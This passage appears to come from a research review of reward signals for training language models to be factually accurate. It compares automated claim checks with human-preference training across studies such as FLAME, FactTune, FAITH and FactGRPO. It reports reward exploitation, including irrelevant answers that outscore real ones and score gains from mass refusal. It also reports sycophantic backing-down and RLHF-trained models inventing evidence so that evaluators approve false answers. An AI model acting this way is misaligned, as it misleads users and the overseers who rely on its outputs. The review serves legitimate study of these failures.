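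| Model | SimpleQA: right | Wrong | Declined | Right, attempted questions | TruthfulQA: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 17.0% |

"Untrained" here means without any of the five methods. None of the methods significantly raised the share of right answers on either test. FactGRPO lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA and FAITH lost about 25. Both losses were already present after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning started. A test of other abilities should reveal this kind of damage.

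The next table covers the biographies. A second language model judged whether each claim was relevant to the question, and irrelevant claims get no credit in the last three columns. Precision is averaged over answers, and an answer with no claims scores zero.

| Model | Claims | Supported | Precision | Supported and relevant | Precision with relevance filter | F₁@20 with relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
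| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 10.6 | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 9.7 | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 10.4 | 28.4% | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 10.0 | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 9.0 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.4 | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's gain in precision with the relevance filter, which came from answers that contained almost nothing. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in F₁@20.

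That second gain depends on the target number of claims, K. The researchers set K to 20, the median number of claims in an earlier group of models. Including the final FactGRPO model would have raised the median to 23, where the gain is no longer significant. In an earlier round of scoring, raising K from 5 to 29 lowered the untrained model's F₁@K from 0.442 to 0.331 for the same answers. The methods still ranked in nearly the same order, so F₁@K is more useful for comparing models at one K than as a measure of accuracy.

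### Higher scores without better answers

KnowRL's released model is the simplest case of a score that rises as a model answers fewer questions. Before training, the model attempted 449 of 500 SimpleQA questions, declined the rest, and got 9 right. After training, it attempted only 35 and got 2 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions therefore rose from 2.0% to 5.7%.

The score nearly tripled, while right answers fell from nine to two. With only 35 attempts, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, so the trained model would mislead a reader much less often. But it improved by becoming more cautious, as in the original KnowRL results.

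FLAME shows a milder version of this pattern in the common test. Its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, although it gave two fewer right answers than the untrained model. FAITH had the opposite result, giving 15 more right answers than the untrained model but about 800 more wrong ones, because it never declined to answer.

The rebuilt version of FAITH never learned to decline, although its own estimates marked between 17% and 56% of the questions as unknown, depending on the dataset. The published method probably explains why. All the fine-tuning examples end in a reference answer, so none of them shows a refusal. The part of the reward that depends on the labels is also, as the formula is written, the same for every answer to a given question, so it cannot make "I don't know" a better choice than a wrong guess.

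Fine-tuning on short reference answers also explains why FAITH's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. A biography whose only claim is supported has perfect precision but an F₁@20 of only 0.095. Precision also depends on how answers without claims are scored. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision is 10.1% if they count as zero and 78.1% if they are excluded.

Amatya and colleagues argue that long answers are a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method. But the latter define their task as giving short answers to factual questions, so a poor biography is weak evidence that the method fails at what it was built for. The TruthfulQA result is more relevant because those questions allow short answers.

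FactGRPO can reward true claims that are irrelevant to the question, as in the earlier answer about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, one version of the model replied that it had no information about him and described garden designers in general. That answer earned 0.93 for factual support and nothing for relevance. A biography with eight supported claims out of ten would earn 0.73 for support and at most 0.1 for relevance, so its total of at most 0.83 would be lower than the score for the answer that contained nothing about Suarez.

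Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their results show only that the reward can be exploited this way. There is little sign that this short training run taught the model to add irrelevant facts. The untrained model wrote about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims per biography, and the FactGRPO model about 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact, the figures were 4.0 and 4.4.

The relevance filter removes too many claims, which makes answers look less relevant than they are. In the study's hand-labelled sample, people agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

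### How far the negative result reaches

The common test trained a single 8-billion-parameter model once with each method. It used smaller training budgets than the original papers and low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones fixed. By Sun's estimate for the same 817 TruthfulQA questions, a test of this size could easily miss a real gain of two or three points.

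A further limit is that the reward-based stage, which followed the initial fine-tuning, changed accuracy on short answers by less than one point and precision on long answers by less than three. When Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with its own training reward, FLAME's model scored below the untrained one, KnowRL's scored about the same, and FactGRPO's scored higher mainly because its answers used the format that its reward requires. Because training barely raised the rewards, these results can't show how accuracy would change if the rewards rose.

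The researchers contacted all five groups of authors about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH authors had replied when the study appeared. They supplied missing data and confirmed that one configuration file was lost. None of the groups seems to have published a response.

The study casts doubt on whether training a standard model with one of these five methods on a modest budget will make it more accurate. It also shows that a published gain can depend on a measure that ignores refusals or the length of answers. It does not refute Chen and colleagues' result at its full training budget. The improvement in FactAlign's released model and FLAME's advantage over ordinary preference training on biographies both remained but were smaller. FLAME's advantage was 2.6 points instead of 5.6.

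The five methods did not include Binary RAR, so the main independent evidence on it is still the rerun in *Only Say What You Know*, which had mixed results.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for training with automated checks. Adapted to factual answers, and with additions from the two studies of evaluation, it would ask for the following:

- the training checker's name, version and settings, and separate details of the checkers used for testing
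- false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own answers, at the start and end of training
- results from a second checker with different evidence, and from a blind hand-labelled sample
- the numbers of supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims per answer, along with precision, K and the treatment of answers without claims
- the numbers of right, wrong and declined short answers, instead of accuracy on attempted questions alone
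- scores on other abilities, including whether the model still follows a supplied document that contradicts its memory
- results for the starting model, the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning, and a run with random rewards
- several training runs on more than one model family, with margins of error
- the overlap between training and test questions, and results on questions written after the model's training data ends
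- the code, the trained models and the checker's individual verdicts

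## How accuracy compares with training on human preferences

A developer who decides against a factual check will usually train on human preferences instead. Most of the gains reported so far are measured from the model's own starting point, so they don't show which kind of training would have left fewer errors.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare the two methods fairly, both training runs should start from the same model, use the same prompts and algorithm, and last equally long, so that only the source of the judgments differs. With DPO, researchers could reuse the same pairs of answers, with people choosing the better answer in one copy and a checker choosing it in the other. The final test should also be neutral, which rules out relying on the claim checker used in training, since it favours the model trained on it, or on a win rate, since it favours the model trained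 on preferences.

None of the studies below meets all of these conditions, but two experiments described earlier come closest. On Qwen3-8B, GRPO with a general judge of quality made long answers less accurate, while GRPO with Binary RAR made them more accurate. In Wu and colleagues' biographies, a reward model fitted to preferences raised factual precision by 7 points, and a full claim check raised it by 21. The check did better in both experiments. The preference signal lowered accuracy only in the first, possibly because Wu and colleagues fixed the length at eight sentences, so adding detail could do little to raise the reward.

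The other direct comparisons are looser:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Also different |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAME*: pairs chosen for helpfulness or for accuracy | Starting model, algorithm | Prompts, number of pairs |
| Tian and colleagues: factual pairs or Meta's RLHF | Pre-trained model | Prompts, algorithm, amount of training |
| Chen and colleagues: reasoning models or their counterparts | Model family | Nearly all of the later training |

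### Agreement with the user

If a user asks where Yo-Yo Ma was born and wrongly adds that it was surely New York, an assistant that agrees is being sycophantic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether the data developers use for preference-based training gives assistants an incentive to do this.

They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a model of the human choices:

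$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Here φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and αᵢ is the strength of the feature's effect. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's views was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. People also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 points. Even effects this small matter when they conflict. Suppose truthfulness alone gives an answer a 55% chance of winning and agreement alone gives it 56%. An answer with both qualities wins 61% of the time when the user is right, but when the user is wrong, the answer that agrees beats the truthful one 51% of the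 time. The data therefore provide almost no training signal for correcting users.

Sharma and colleagues also tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to a correct answer, the assistants often backed down, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. These tests show that the behaviour was common, but they did not include the same models before RLHF, so they do not show that training on human preferences caused it.

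In a further experiment that bears more directly on the cause, the researchers optimized answers against the preference model from Claude 2's training, and some kinds of sycophancy increased while others decreased. They then gave the same preference model a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for truthful answers. When they picked the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, the chosen answers were more truthful with this dialogue than without it. The preference model could therefore reward truthful answers more than it normally did, so missing knowledge was not the whole problem.

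Newer work narrows the criticism that preference data teach flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreeing was appropriate. The effect also varied in size between collections. A developer would therefore have to check for pressure to agree in the particular dataset and topics being used.

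It is also unclear what a rater's choice means when the rater doesn't know the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research in which people give opinions they don't hold, and in which the results shift sharply once "I don't know" becomes an option. In their own data, which concern harm, leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Extending this to facts is an inference, but it seems reasonable that a rater who has never heard of a cellist and must still choose between two birthplaces will choose on some other basis, such as fluency.

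### Wrong answers that people approve

Raters can also fail when they have the evidence in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with PPO, using one reward model fitted to general preferences from the website Chatbot Arena and another fitted to people's evaluations of this task. A second model wrote computer programs.

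They then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who could program, to judge outputs from before and after training. Neither group knew which model had produced an output. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
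|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluations of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in every case while correctness barely changed, so the training made the models' errors harder to notice. With the reward model built for this task, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They reported that the trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. Collecting new ratings from the same people would have done little to fix this, because their approval had become a less reliable sign of correctness.

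The time limit explains part of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Raters who took more time would probably have done better, but the preferences that developers collect at scale often come from people who work quickly.

In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues used an automatic check as the reward because they had too few human evaluations of programs to fit a reward model. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because their evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own, whereas the full benchmark has 34 tests per problem on average. The check passed many incorrect programs, and training on it produced the same gap between approval and correctness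 as training on the reward models did. Replacing human ratings with an automatic check doesn't help if the check is no more thorough than the human evaluators.

### Where human feedback helped

Training on human feedback has also been associated with large gains in accuracy. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, GPT-3 made up information in 41% of its answers on tasks where the answer should use only the text in the prompt, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3.

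GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, however, so this comparison combines the effects of training on human-written examples and on human preferences. A version trained only on the examples produced made-up information less often than the final model, which suggests that training on preferences did not cause the improvement on those tasks.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives a cleaner comparison. Before RLHF, GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and afterwards it did much better. But its confidence became less reliable. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.007 to 0.074.

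Human feedback seems most likely to improve accuracy where the error is easy to see. A rater can compare an answer with a text in the prompt and may well recognize a popular myth, but would have to look up an obscure person's birth year to know it was wrong. Raters don't always use the information in front of them, though, as the three-minute evaluators show.

### Factual pairs against ordinary RLHF

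For their method, FactTune, Tian and colleagues trained with DPO, which can also be used with human choices, but they used an automatic check to pick the better answer in each pair. The training prompts were 900 questions about 150 medical conditions and requests for biographies of 288 well-known people. These yielded up to about 13,000 pairs for each task.

The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The numbers of correct and wrong claims are averages per answer, and precision is the share of claims that were correct, as reported in the paper.

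| Training | Biographies: correct / wrong | Precision | Medical answers: correct / wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 68.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 | 62.7% |
| Meta's RLHF (Llama-2-Chat) | 21.4 / 6.3 | 77.4% | 9.6 / 6.7 | 61.9% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia check | 19.3 / 2.8 | 88.0% | 13.3 / 3.0 | 80.9% |
| FactTune, model's own confidence | 12.7 / 3.7 | 79.7% | 12.8 / 5.2 | 71.0% |
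| Meta's RLHF, then FactTune with Wikipedia | 20.0 / 4.4 | 82.1% | 11.9 / 6.2 | 66.7% |

Compared with fine-tuning only, the Wikipedia check reduced wrong claims by 57% in biographies and 52% in medical answers. For the older Llama 1, the reductions were 43% and 39%. Compared with Llama-2-Chat, the share of wrong claims fell by 47% and 50%. (The abstract gives 53% for biographies, which does not match the error rates in the results.)

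The comparison with Llama-2-Chat favours FactTune, which was trained on the two tasks in the test, whereas Meta trained Llama-2-Chat for general conversation. The run in the last row started from Llama-2-Chat, which removes part of that advantage, and precision rose by only about 5 points on each task. When the researchers trained Llama-2-Chat on one task and tested it on the other, the gains shrank to 2.2 points for biographies and 1.6 for medical answers. Much of the difference between FactTune and Llama-2-Chat therefore seems to come from training on the kinds of question used in the test, but the researchers did not train a model with human preferences on the same prompts, which would have tested this directly.

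Both training and testing used FActScore, so the gains could have been partly an artefact of the checker. In the paper's first version, people confirmed the improvement by checking answers from Llama 1 against Wikipedia. They put the precision of biographies at 58.2% before FactTune and 84.6% after it, a gain about as large as FActScore measured. For medical answers they found a gain of 18 points, which FActScore overstated as 27.

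There was a price in style. GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained model more fluent than the fine-tuned one on only 33% of samples.

### When better answers make a worse model

*FLAME* compares training on pairs chosen for helpfulness with training on pairs chosen for accuracy. It starts with a small experiment that suggests a risk in training on expert answers. Giving Llama 2 retrieved documents raised the factual precision of its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then trained the model, without documents, to prefer those answers to its own. Its precision fell to 23.5%, and the number of wrong claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9.

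The preferred answers were more accurate on average, but they contained facts that the model had never learned, and *FLAME* attributes the damage to this unfamiliar information. The model presumably learned to give such details without learning the facts behind them. When both answers in a pair came from the model and FActScore picked the better one, precision rose to 41.6%. Training on accurate judgments can therefore still do harm, depending on who wrote the answers. Human raters who preferred an expert's answer to the model's could cause the same problem.

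In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then created two kinds of DPO pairs from the model's own answers. For the helpfulness pairs, the fine-tuned model judged its own answers. The accuracy pairs consisted of the answers with the highest and lowest precision, as measured by a claim checker with retrieved documents. No people compared answers, so this experiment tests a preference for helpfulness rather than human preferences. Only the Llama-2-Chat row involves RLHF.

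| Training | Win rate against helpfulness pairs | Biographies: precision | Biographies: correct / wrong claims | Alpaca-Fact: precision | FAVA: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 | 38.6% | 54.4% |
| Helpfulness pairs | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% | 52.9% |
| Accuracy pairs | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 | 48.2% | 57.9% |
| Both kinds | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% | 56.4% |
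| Full *FLAME* method | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% | 58.9% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 66.2% | 33.2% | 23.4 / 43.6 | 39.3% | 47.5% |

FAVA, like Alpaca-Fact, is a set of requests for facts. For factual instructions, the full method also fine-tunes on answers generated by the pre-trained model instead of human-written ones, which may contain facts the model didn't learn in pre-training.

Training for helpfulness added an average of 3.5 correct claims and 8.2 wrong ones to each biography. Only 30% of the added claims were correct, well below the average for the claims already there. On Alpaca-Fact, though, precision rose by 3 points. On FAVA, precision fell by 1.5 points when averaged over answers, but the totals imply that the share of all claims that were correct rose from 45% to 51%. The claim that preference training harms accuracy is therefore well supported here only for biographies.

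Fine-tuning on human-written answers reduced accuracy more than training on the helpfulness pairs did. With a few example biographies in its prompt, the pre-trained model had a precision of 53.1%. Fine-tuning lowered this to 44.7%, and the helpfulness pairs lowered it by a further 2.4 points. Before blaming RLHF for a loss of accuracy, a developer should test the model as it was before RLHF.

Llama-2-Chat looks accurate in Tian and colleagues' results but inaccurate in those of *FLAME*. The models differed in size, but the prompts probably matter more. Tian and colleagues asked for one paragraph about a well-known person and got about 28 claims. *FLAME* set no length, covered rarer names and got 67 claims. The number of correct claims was similar (21.4 and 23.4), while wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 43.6. How accurate a preference-trained model seems can thus depend largely on how far the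 prompt lets it go beyond the facts it has learned.

In Amatya and colleagues' rebuilt version, the full method kept less than half of its advantage over ordinary preference training.

### Reasoning models and the limits of a mathematics check

Chen and colleagues found that two reasoning models made more factual errors than their non-reasoning counterparts on the same six sets of questions used to test their own method. Reasoning models owe much of their skill to training on checked mathematics and code, so this result suggests that checks do not in general make models more truthful.

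| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, had lower precision than their counterparts on every set. DeepSeek-R1 also gave fewer supported claims than V3, so it did not trade accuracy for detail. QwQ did to some extent, except in biographies, where it gave about as many supported claims as its counterpart (10.7 against 10.1) and roughly twice as many unsupported ones. GPT-4o still judged the less accurate model's answers to be better overall in both comparisons.

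Chen and colleagues suggest that training aimed mostly at mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy. This is a hypothesis, because the models in each pair differ in much more than the reward. DeepSeek-R1's training also included a reward model for helpfulness, so it did not learn from automated checks alone. In addition, people did not verify VeriScore's results.

*Tulu 3* provides a more controlled measurement because it reports the same model's scores on the same tests before and after training on mathematics and instructions with automated checks. Scores on the two tests of factual knowledge fell only slightly. Training with automated checks alone, at least in a short run, seems to have little effect on factual knowledge.

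The mathematics of the update shows why nobody should expect more. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises factual accuracy fastest, and let u be the update that training applies. The change in factual accuracy is then approximately

$$\Delta \approx g \cdot u$$

Training a model with a reward that checks only mathematics answers can raise or lower its factual accuracy as a side effect, and nothing in the reward corrects a fall. Practice in careful reasoning could help the model with questions that require combining several facts, but it can't supply a date the model never learned.

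A model's habit of always answering may carry over to new kinds of questions more easily than its skill does. Right-or-wrong rewards give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that has learned to attempt every problem may also attempt every question about people. Damani and colleagues saw something similar with confidence. After right-or-wrong training on one set of questions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened on six other sets.

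### What OpenAI's 2025 figures show

Later measurements are consistent with this account but do not prove it. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini includes results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

The newer o3 was right more often than o1 but also wrong about twice as often. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall. If both columns are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%, and accuracy on attempted questions fell from 75% to 64%. A model that has learned more facts but guesses more readily would produce this pattern. The smaller o4-mini had learned fewer facts and guessed almost as readily as o3.

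Four months later, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that the share of factual claims with errors was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and 26% lower for its faster version than for GPT-4o. The tests used prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, and the models could browse the web. A language model with web access graded the claims, and people agreed with its verdicts on 75% of the claims they checked.

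Long reasoning and factual accuracy are therefore compatible. But OpenAI has not described how it trained GPT-5 for accuracy or published a version of the model without that training, so the improvement could come from a factual check, better use of search, more knowledge or declining to answer more often. These figures show how accurate a laboratory can make a model, but the only evidence about which methods work still comes from small open experiments.

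### Combining preferences with a check

Most developers want answers that are both useful and true, so they usually have to choose how to mix the two signals. *FLAME* uses separate pairs for each. In the table above, the mixture kept the win rate of helpfulness training and recovered about half of the precision in biographies that helpfulness training had lost or failed to gain.

The researchers also tried a single score, which added a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5 to five times the share of claims that were supported. One point of helpfulness is then worth 20 points of precision, so an answer rated 5 with half of its claims supported scores 7.5 and beats an answer rated 3 with 80% supported, which scores 7. Training on pairs chosen by this score gave almost the same results as training on separate pairs, with a win rate of 50.1% and a precision of 45.1% on biographies. At least at this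 weight, using both measures seems to matter more than how they are combined.

It helps to apply the check only to instructions that call for facts. In *FLAME*, a model first identified these instructions, so that a story about a pig on the moon would not lose points for inaccuracy. Without this step, precision on biographies was 1.8 points higher, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. When the model also skipped individual sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Of course", precision fell by 2 points, probably because the model often misjudged which sentences to skip.

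Other mixtures intervene at different points:

- Chen and colleagues' relevance term adds a preference to a factual reward during online training.
- A 2025 method that Chen and colleagues describe adds fact-checking programs to a reward model of human preferences, then uses the combined score to choose DPO pairs.
- *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) keeps existing preference pairs and uses a yes-or-no label for factual accuracy to correct those in which preference and accuracy disagree.

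The last approach is attractive to developers who already have a large preference dataset, because it needs one label per answer instead of new comparisons. Any errors in those labels carry over into training.

### The signals side by side

The figures in this table come from different models and tests, so they show the direction and rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank the signals.

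| Signal | What it rewards | Typical error | Best evidence on accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Answers that people like | Approves convincing errors and agreement with the user | Mixed: GPT-4 improved on TruthfulQA; Wen and colleagues found almost no gain in correctness | Paid raters and a reward model |
| A model's preferences | Helpful, detailed answers | Overlooks false details | *FLAME*: biographies from 44.7% to 42.3% precision | One or more judgments per answer |
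| Reference answer | A match with a stored answer | Rejects valid wordings; encourages guessing if abstaining earns nothing | Wei and colleagues: from 52.9% to 74.5% right on attempted questions, with more abstention | An answer key and a cheap matcher or judge |
| Claim-by-claim check | Claims that documents support | Rejects true claims with little documentation | Tian and colleagues: biographies from 68.7% to 88.0% precision; Amatya and colleagues found little gain in smaller runs | Many searches and judgments per answer |
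| Verdict on the whole answer | No conflict with retrieved text | Passes inventions that no source contradicts | Binary RAR: hallucination rate from 61.9% to 37.5%; almost no gain in a rerun | Searches in advance, one judgment per answer |
| Constitution | A judge's reading of written principles | Repeats the judge's false beliefs | Bai and colleagues did not measure factual accuracy | A short document and a judge |
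| Rubric | Points on a list | Ignores errors that the list leaves out | Ryu and colleagues: correctness from 4.90 to 3.77 out of 7 with a plain rubric | A rubric for each question and a judge |
| Majority vote | The policy's most common answer | Reinforces a shared misconception | Yang and colleagues: GPQA from 25.8% to 23.7% after training on mathematics | Extra samples only |
| Mathematics or code check | Correct solutions | Leaves factual claims unchecked | *Tulu 3*: PopQA from 29.3% to 29.1% | Little computing per check |
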